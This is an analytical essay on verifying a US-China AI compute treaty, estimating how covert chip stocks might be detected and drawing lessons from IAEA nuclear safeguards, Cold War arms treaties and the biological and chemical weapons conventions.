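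The smuggling record suggests that 1.4 percent is a realistic upper figure only if enforcement is much better than the United States has achieved. If smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents and the public allegations cover nearly 300,000, more than 360,000 left no public trace. Those untraced chips are about 1.8 percent of the world's stock in 2025. But a hidden stock doesn't grow without more smuggling, and the same 660,000 would be only a third of a percent of the world's stock in 2029. The share therefore stays low if enforcement improves while legal production grows rapidly.

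The percentages describe only what China could divert without getting caught at the start. The authors expect further chances to find the project once it is running, and think existing methods would very likely detect one with 500,000 H100-equivalents. Such a project would draw about 125 megawatts even if each H100-equivalent needed only a quarter of the power it does today. By 2040 they expect to be very confident that no covert project exists, but that confidence depends partly on lie detectors much better than today's.

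*Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and it lists the topic among those where more research would help most.

### What several sources add up to

MIRI is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes it highly unlikely that anyone could keep an illicit training operation secret, even one spread across sites.

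Suppose that sales records, satellites, power records and human sources each have a 20 percent chance per year of exposing a particular secret project. If they are independent, the chance that all four miss it for a year is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 59 percent. The equivalent monthly rate is

−ln(0.41) / 12 ≈ 0.074 findings a month

which is more than twice the rate that deters cheating in Gan's model, but less than a third of the rate that catches 95 percent of breakouts within a year. To reach 95 percent, each of the four sources would need a 53 percent chance, or inspectors would need 14 independent sources as good as these.

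Now suppose that the sources are not independent. Half of all possible projects are so small or so well guarded that none of the four can find them. Each source has a 40 percent chance of finding any of the others, so its average is still 20 percent. The chance of exposing a project within a year is then

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 44 percent

In the worst case, all four sources succeed or fail together, and three of them add nothing.

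| How the four sources are related | Chance of exposure in a year | Average findings a month |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 59% | 0.074 |
| half of all projects are invisible to all four | 44% | 0.048 |
| all succeed or fail together | 20% | 0.019 |

The bottom rate is too low to deter cheating in Gan's model, although each source is exactly as good as in the top row.

Correlation between sources reduces the chance of detection even more over a longer period. With independent sources, a project would have about one chance in 7,500 of staying secret for ten years. But if half of all projects are invisible to every source, the chance of exposure can't exceed 50 percent, however long inspectors wait. If a secret project needs more than a decade, like the one in Plan A, the other side has plenty of time to look for it, but the time helps only if at least one source can detect that kind of project.

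The 20 percent figure is invented, and evidence for a better number is scarce. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of chip diversion has been publicly exposed. If that took two years, all public sources together exposed about 13 percent a year, which is less than the example assumes for one source. Intelligence agencies probably knew more than the public did, and a treaty would give them new tools. Still, the example probably overstates inspectors' chances of catching a cheater, particularly if the cheater is a state.

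It also counts only findings that amount to proof, which can come long after the first suspicions. In the largest smuggling case so far, involving servers from the American company Supermicro, US officials put a hold on shipments to the suspected front company long before an indictment made the allegations public.

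## What do nuclear safeguards show about catching cheats in time?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, commits states without nuclear weapons never to make them. It also requires them to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that they comply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven members that pursued nuclear weapons anyway. Inspections exposed only North Korea's program and missed the secret plants, research or purchases of the other six. Yet none of the seven acquired a bomb while still in the treaty.

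### How safeguards work

A state starts by declaring its nuclear facilities and how much uranium and plutonium each one holds. The IAEA tracks these materials because producing them is the hardest step in making a bomb, harder than designing or assembling it. Inspectors then check each facility's accounts, much as an auditor would check a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

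Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 600 and ships 500. It should end with 300, but inspectors measure 295. The missing 5 kilograms could be in a secret workshop or stuck in the pipes, or the gap could be a measurement error of less than 1 percent. Inspectors can't accuse a state every time this happens, so the IAEA usually sets its statistical tests to raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time.

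Because the accounts leave room for doubt, inspectors also seal containers and install cameras. If a seal is intact and the footage shows that nobody touched the container, they don't have to measure its contents again. Inspectors also compare the buildings with the floor plans and make some visits at random. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists tricks they have to expect, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection, and someone hiding chips could use versions of all three.

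### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans inspections around two numbers for each nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. A timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing. It should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary, and the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition.

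| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| the same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | the same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| the same materials in used reactor fuel | the same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

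Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. Natural and low-enriched uranium have the longest conversion times because a state would have to enrich them further to make a bomb. Used fuel takes months to convert because the state has to separate the plutonium.

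For everything else, the IAEA assumes the worst case, in which the state already has a secret workshop, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the other parts of the bomb.

Even so, the goals for the most dangerous materials are loose. A state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. If inspectors detect a diversion only when the conversion time runs out, other governments have almost no time to respond. Baker also reports criticism that the significant quantities are two to eight times too high and that the goals predate faster enrichment methods.

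The IAEA aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive materials. That is close to what a treaty would need against a breakout to superintelligence, but the target covers only material that a state has declared. Baker found that no state had tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these inspections. The inspections may have deterred some governments, but several others built secret facilities instead.

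### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq secretly pursued a nuclear bomb through the 1980s, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and the inspectors didn't notice. The program came to light only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, by which time Iraq had nearly succeeded. Inspectors then returned with much greater powers under a United Nations resolution and dismantled the program.

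The inspectors had been doing the job that governments gave them. NPT members sign comprehensive safeguards agreements, which in principle cover all their nuclear material but in practice gave inspectors few ways to investigate undeclared sites. Baker lists experts' explanations for this gap. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most countries could not build a complete set of plants on their own. They also thought that governments would refuse more intrusive inspections and that the IAEA had no good way to find hidden sites. Iraq proved them wrong about the intelligence agencies, and the prospect of an Iraqi bomb made governments more willing to accept inspections.

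The IAEA began by using powers it already had. For example, inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and test the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to remove completely. Other changes needed each state's consent, so in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement for them, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it has to report much more, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, although the state may offer a nearby location if it can't provide access. Inspectors therefore check whether a declaration is complete as well as whether it is correct.

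Baker concludes that even under the Additional Protocol, inspectors depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, because the IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for finding undeclared sites. He reports no major failure of safeguards in states with the protocol, but calls the system nearly untested against secret weapons work. The IAEA's evaluations are also slow. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

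A compute treaty that allowed inspections only at declared data centers would repeat the mistake made in nuclear safeguards before 1991. Inspectors would need the right to visit suspicious buildings from the start, because the parties might not get a chance to fix the treaty after a rival's secret project nearly succeeded.

### North Korea

North Korea accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1992 and declared how much plutonium it had produced. Helped by tips from other governments, the first inspections found within about a year that it had processed more than it claimed. When inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT.

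A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in 1994 but broke down in 2002. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Other governments had about 14 years' warning of that test but lacked an effective response, since inspectors had no power to stop the program themselves.

### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the NPT, so comprehensive safeguards did not cover the program. Other governments strongly suspected it, especially after a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in 1977. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 but kept the bombs secret until 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that it had already dismantled them.

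The inspectors had to work out whether any bomb material was left. They could compare the country's stock of enriched uranium with years of production records, and the government wanted them to succeed. Baker says the IAEA learned from this cooperation what it takes to verify that a country has no undeclared facilities.

Inspectors would face a similar task on the first day of a compute treaty, when each country declares the chips it already owns. They could check the declaration only if manufacturers and data centers had kept their sales and installation records. Governments could require companies to keep those records now, before anyone agrees on a treaty.

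### Iran and the 2015 deal

An exiled opposition group revealed in 2002 that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then found that Iran had been working on centrifuges since the 1980s without telling the IAEA. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003. Iran says its program has always been peaceful. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, which imposed sanctions when Iran refused to stop enriching uranium.

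In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council would end its earlier sanctions resolutions only after the IAEA reported that it had verified a list of Iranian actions, according to a text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

The American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time to at least a year. In this deal, breakout time meant the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time needed to build the bomb. Breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium a country already has, how enriched that uranium is, and how fast its centrifuges can enrich more.

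Most of the work of enrichment comes early. By the standard formula, enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, the highest level the deal allowed, takes about 70 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Enriching it to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work. The deal therefore kept Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium too small for one bomb and left Iran about 5,000 old centrifuges for enrichment. Each does roughly one unit of work a year. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000 units starting from natural uranium, so it would have taken Iran about a year, and inspectors at the plants would have had many chances to notice.

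The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. About a year later, Iran began to exceed them openly. It built up its stock of enriched uranium, installed faster centrifuges, and from 2021 enriched some uranium to 60 percent. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2023 that the breakout time had fallen from about twelve months to about twelve days.

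Inspectors watched much of this happen. They could detect a breakout as well as before, but detection now left much less time to respond because Iran could start so close to weapons grade. A compute treaty would have the same problem if it let each side keep large numbers of chips for inference. Inspectors can shorten the head start from a secret breakout, but only limits on declared chips can slow down an open one. A country with 10 million declared H100-equivalents could announce that it was leaving and, in principle, perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 28 hours.

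### Iran since 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew all its inspectors. This chronology comes from the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

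Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They have since returned to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power plant, but not to the bombed ones. According to the November report, the IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. At 60 percent enrichment, the highly enriched uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten significant quantities.

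The IAEA therefore told its members that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports. Iran may not have moved the uranium, though. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that there was a widespread impression that it was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the attacks.

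Inspectors know even less about Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying that it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

A second war began in February 2026 and brought more attacks on nuclear facilities. Iran argues that it can't safely admit inspectors to bombed sites, and that normal inspections can't resume while the American president threatens further attacks. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports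 Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can each veto such action.

The IAEA can go from inspecting almost daily to having almost no information within weeks. It calls this losing "continuity of knowledge", because seals, cameras and regular visits no longer link each measurement to the next. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure the whole stock of nuclear material again.

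### How chips differ from uranium and plutonium

Weapons-usable uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are scarce and emit radiation. Only a few plants make new AI chips, but millions of chips already exist. MIRI's draft treaty regulates any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, less than a millionth of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium pass through pipes and tanks as powders, liquids and gases, so even an honest plant can't account for every gram. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors who expect 10,000 and find 9,990 know that ten are missing, without allowing for measurement error.

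Nuclear technology and AI chips both have civilian uses, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. But fuel for power reactors can't go straight into a bomb, and the months of further work give inspectors time to notice. Chips provide no such delay, because they can switch from inference to forbidden training within minutes, without leaving their racks. The nearest nuclear equivalent is secretly putting uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium. To catch this kind of cheating, inspectors have to monitor what the equipment does as well as count it.

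Nuclear work also leaves traces for much longer than computing does. In Iran, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, which helped establish that undeclared activities had taken place there. An empty data center might still have power lines and cooling equipment, but nothing left inside would show what its chips had computed.

A gap in monitoring is therefore more dangerous for chips than for uranium. If inspectors lost access to a site with 10,000 H100s for one week, its operator could complete six runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. When the inspectors returned, they might find every chip in place while the operator kept copies of the new models elsewhere. By contrast, a state that diverts uranium from a declared stock leaves a shortage that inspectors can still measure later.

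The fastest nuclear conversion takes 7 to 10 days, while the same 10,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. But one significant quantity of nuclear material could make a bomb, whereas a model trained slightly past MIRI's limit might not be dangerous at all. A secret project to build superintelligence could take years, which would give inspectors more time than these short runs suggest.

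### What Baker thinks carries over

Baker describes his conclusion as qualified optimism. He considers rules on large training runs, which inspectors would check using monitoring features built into the chips. He expects the main obstacles to be secrecy, cost, and a lack of precedents and legal powers. For each obstacle, he finds a nuclear agreement that worked despite facing a similar or worse one. For example, nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and some allowed inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs.

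Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centers would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. Every strong nuclear inspection system began with weaker legal powers. IAEA safeguards first covered only research reactors, then expanded to all of a state's declared facilities, and included the search for undeclared ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

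He therefore recommends two preparations. Engineers should develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments should set up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly when they have the political will. (Baker wrote the study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, and later led the RAND paper on six layers of evidence.)

The precedents show that none of these obstacles has to be fatal, but Baker draws those precedents from different agreements, and a compute treaty would face all the obstacles at once. His cost estimate also assumes that the rules cover compute-intensive work in data centers and that people can't get around them with consumer chips. A treaty that regulated clusters of 17 chips would probably require inspections at many more sites.

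Baker's advice to start small is sensible if there is time to improve the system. Nuclear safeguards took decades to develop, and the biggest improvement came after a failure that the world survived. Baker also wrote before Iran shut out inspectors in 2025. His review of what safeguards detected is still useful, but inspectors' access now looks less secure than it did in 2023.

### A significant quantity of compute

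A significant quantity of plutonium is a weight. For compute, it has to be a number of chips multiplied by the time they run. At the training speed assumed in MIRI's thresholds, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 32 H100s running for a year. The counterpart of the conversion time is

time to finish a forbidden run = chip-hours needed / number of chips

Inspectors can use this to decide how often to check. The table shows how many H100s an operator would need to finish a forbidden run between two checks, if the run started just after the first.

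| Time between checks | H100s needed for 10²⁴ FLOP | H100s needed for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11,700 | 11.7 million |
| 30 days | 390 | 390,000 |
| 90 days | 130 | 130,000 |
| 1 year | 32 | 32,000 |

MIRI's draft requires states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days. Any site with more than about 130 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP between updates, so it would need more frequent or continuous monitoring. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, quarterly checks would be frequent enough for all but the largest sites.

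A cheater could also use a few chips for a long time. The IAEA uses an overall balance of nuclear material to catch slow diversions and more frequent checks to catch sudden ones. A compute treaty could do the same by balancing each site's chip-hours once a year and monitoring large sites continuously. Its designers should also be as pessimistic as the IAEA and assume that the cheater already has the code, the data and the best training methods, and needs only time on the chips.

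Inspectors can use these numbers to work out how quickly they must act to enforce a cap, but not how quickly they must act to prevent a breakout to superintelligence. That would depend on how much compute a secret project needs and how long it would take, and nobody knows either number. Physicists in 1940 similarly could not have set a significant quantity for uranium, because their estimates of what a bomb needed were still so far apart. Cautious treaty parties would use the low end of the plausible range and revise it as methods improve.

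The timeliness goal also has to be shorter than the time the project would take, because the other side needs time to respond. If a secret project would take twelve months and a response would take four, inspectors have only eight months to find it. In Gan's model, they would need a rate of 0.37 findings a month to have a 95 percent chance of finding it in time, compared with 0.25 if they had the full year.

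The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a violation. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* notes that governments have never agreed on a definition of safeguards non-compliance. In theory, according to Baker, the IAEA can report a state only because it can't verify the state's compliance. In practice, it seems to wait for fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. A compute treaty could set a firmer rule in advance, such as requiring an emergency meeting whenever more than 280,000 chip-hours at a site are unexplained.

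## How have arms treaties between rivals held up?

The IAEA, an international agency, mostly checks on states that have given up nuclear weapons. In a compute treaty between the United States and China, two powerful rivals would limit something both want to keep and would check on each other. The closest precedents are the arms treaties that Washington and Moscow have signed since 1972 and the worldwide bans on biological and chemical weapons.

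An arms treaty between rivals can fail because nobody notices cheating in time, because the other side notices but can't stop it, or because a party no longer wants the limits even if its rival keeps to them. Better inspections directly address only the first of these problems.

| Treaty | How the parties checked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I and II (signed 1972 and 1979) | satellites | loss of interest |
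| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972–2002) | satellites | slow response to an illegal radar, later loss of interest |
| Biological Weapons Convention (since 1975) | no inspections | failure to detect |
| INF Treaty (1988–2019) | inspections until 2001, satellites throughout | failure to respond, loss of interest |
| START (1994–2009) | satellites and up to 28 inspections a year | little; it ran its full term |
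| Chemical Weapons Convention (since 1997) | inspections, mainly of declared sites | failure to detect and to respond in Syria |
| New START (2011–2026) | satellites and up to 18 inspections a year, none after March 2020 | failure to respond, loss of interest |

### Watching from space

The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, froze the number of launchers each side had for long-range missiles. Neither country admitted inspectors. Each relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide launchers from them. The negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could show missile silos but not the warheads inside. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing within the limits.

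The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never approved the treaty. Both governments said they would respect its limits anyway. In 1986 President Reagan, who had long opposed the treaty, cited Soviet violations and abandoned it.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against long-range missiles so that neither side could hope to strike first and block the retaliation. It allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could also help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft, but the rule was mainly about a radar's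 location and direction, which satellites could see.

The Soviet Union let a group of American congressmen look around the unfinished radar in 1987. Two years later it agreed to tear the radar down and admitted that it had broken the treaty. The dispute had lasted six years, but the radar never operated, so the delay did the United States little harm.

The treaty ended after President George W. Bush withdrew the United States in 2002 to build defenses against smaller states' missiles. The Soviet Union had warned that such a withdrawal would give it reason to leave START, the main treaty on long-range weapons. Russia nevertheless stayed in START and negotiated a further agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

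### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors also watched missiles being destroyed.

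American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile banned by the INF Treaty. The plant had made the banned SS-20 and still made the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body that ran the American inspections, the monitoring had lasted more than six years when it continued under START as a way to count mobile missiles. This is the best precedent for inspecting chip plants, though chips would be harder to monitor because they are small enough to smuggle out in a suitcase.

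The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. They said Russia tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other kinds of missile, and over short distances from a mobile one. The United States raised the issue with Russia as early as 2013, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that supports arms control. It made the accusation public in 2014, and Russia had deployed the missile by early 2017. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometers and made its own accusations about American missile-defense launchers in Europe.

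The United States left the treaty in 2019. American officials had detected the new Russian missile years before Russia deployed it, so the main failure was in the response. Longer inspections might not have helped, because inspectors had visited sites connected with the old missiles, not the new one. Both countries had also lost interest in the treaty. China had never joined, and it had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty banned the United States and Russia from having.

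### Counting launchers and counting warheads

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, took effect in December 1994 and ran until December 2009. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. It allowed 28 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

START assigned each type of missile and bomber an agreed number of warheads and multiplied it by the number of those missiles or bombers, so inspectors did not have to establish how many warheads each side had really deployed. In July 2009 this method put the United States at over 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon said the true number was below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. A compute treaty could similarly assume that every declared chip trains at full speed all the time. Inspectors would then only have to count chips,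 but a company that used its chips for inference would use up its allowance as fast as one that trained new models.

New START, which replaced START in 2011, counted the actual warheads on missiles. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads, counting each bomber as one, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so that neither could keep a large reserve for a breakout.

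Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

Suppose a country with 400 deployed missiles secretly put three extra warheads on 20 of them. That would add 60 warheads, about 4 percent of the limit. If each of the ten visits picked one of the 400 missiles at random, the chance of finding an overloaded one would be

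1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

in a year and 92 percent in five years. If the country overloaded 200 missiles, adding 600 warheads, inspectors would almost certainly find one within a year. So ten visits a year were enough to catch a large violation quickly and a small one eventually, which is roughly what "effective" verification requires.

The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) reports that the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in spring 2020. That is about 36 a year, the full quota for both sides together. The two countries had also exchanged 21,727 notifications about launcher movements and other activities.

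Inspections stopped for 14 months between START and New START. In 2009 Senator Jon Kyl, who later led the opposition to New START, warned that the United States would lose a significant source of information when START expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. But the gap did less harm than a similar gap at a data center would, because inspectors could still count the missiles and warheads when they returned.

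### New START without inspectors

Inspections did not resume after the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors and complained that its own inspectors lacked equal access. In November it called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes, the Arms Control Association reports. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, his conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that arms control talks include Britain and France.

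Russia stopped sending data and notifications under New START but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States withheld its own data in return. The State Department (2023) called these countermeasures proportionate and reversible and said they were meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but they failed to do so.

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) still expresses high confidence that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. The State Department could not certify that Russia was complying, although it did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security.

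The Federation of American Scientists notes that this assessment of the warheads came from national technical means, not inspections. Satellites and other intelligence were therefore enough to rule out a big violation but not a small one. The State Department argued that inspections and data exchanges would have been uniquely valuable for judging compliance with the warhead limit, though they would still have left some uncertainty. It also thought the risk of being caught during an inspection could deter Russia from making false declarations.

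In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States did not formally reply. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, with Trump calling for a better one (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). An American official complained that New START left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, and wanted a new agreement to address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join, saying that the two larger powers should cut first. A few days after the treaty ended, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

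The two sides have negotiated little since then. In August 2026 Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, quoted a source who said there was no dialogue on the subject. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that they set no deadline or format for the talks and did not commit to a new treaty.

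New START lost its inspections because of a war unrelated to missile numbers, and it ended because Washington wanted a different agreement. A compute treaty could similarly lose its inspectors during a crisis over Taiwan. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

With no treaty, the two nuclear arsenals could nearly double if both sides loaded every available missile and bomber, though the Federation of American Scientists considers that highly unlikely. The United States could arm its bombers within days or weeks, but loading its submarines would take many months, and refilling empty missile silos could take several years. Each side would therefore have time to see a large buildup and respond with its own reserves. If one side suddenly switched its declared chips to training,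 the other would not have that time.

### A treaty with no inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union began to greatly expand its germ weapons program, much of it inside an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. The scale of the program became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. A second senior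 scientist, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992, the same year President Yeltsin acknowledged the program.

The program went undetected for about fifteen years, even though it was enormous. Its laboratories and fermenters looked much like those of the vaccine industry, and satellite images could not show what was growing inside them. The case supports Baker and colleagues' emphasis on whistleblowers, but it also shows that a state can wait many years for one.

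The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them, so it had little to lose by signing a ban it could not check. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added visits to laboratories, arguing that the visits would not catch cheaters and would expose commercial and defense secrets.

### Declared and undeclared chemical weapons

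The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger verification. Its members declare their stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit commercial chemical plants. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 metric tons. A member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, but none ever has.

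Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW experts began to question the declaration in 2014 because it did not match their samples and interviews, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

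The inspectors had therefore detected that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they didn't know what was missing or where it was. The response was also weak. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the investigators' mandate, and the convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the program, compared with the 27 his government declared.

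### The critics' reading

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, draw the bleakest conclusion from this history. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They cite the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War. Germany broke the treaty and rearmed, and the other parties knew about the violations but lacked the political will to enforce it. They say that the Soviet Union and later Russia also had an extremely poor compliance record.

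Dodge and Hochberg's argument depends on the fact that courts, Congress and a free press make it hard for the US government to cheat, while an authoritarian rival can sign a treaty and ignore it. The cheater also learns more about the forbidden technology than the country that obeys the ban. They expect China to cheat on an AI agreement, and to favor one because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They add that inspectors cannot tell what an AI model is for, since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack.

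They also cite the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book *House of Cards* argued that arms control must fail. Gray saw a paradox in it: the hostility that makes two states need an agreement also prevents them from reaching a useful one, and friendly states can have an agreement but hardly need it. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their article that mentions Gray, including the passage on what inspectors can't see.)

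Some of this account is hard to dispute. The Soviet biological program fits it almost perfectly. The Treaty of Versailles fits too, although the winners of a war imposed it on the loser, and their inspectors left Germany in 1927. Germany's rearmament is the clearest example of a known violation that became decisive, and better detection would not have prevented it.

Most of the other violations were small or visible early. The Krasnoyarsk radar never became operational, and American officials had years of warning before Russia deployed its banned cruise missile. In early 2023 the State Department judged that if Russia had exceeded New START's warhead limit in 2022, the excess was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In such cases the United States could safely spend years complaining, because it kept thousands of nuclear warheads.

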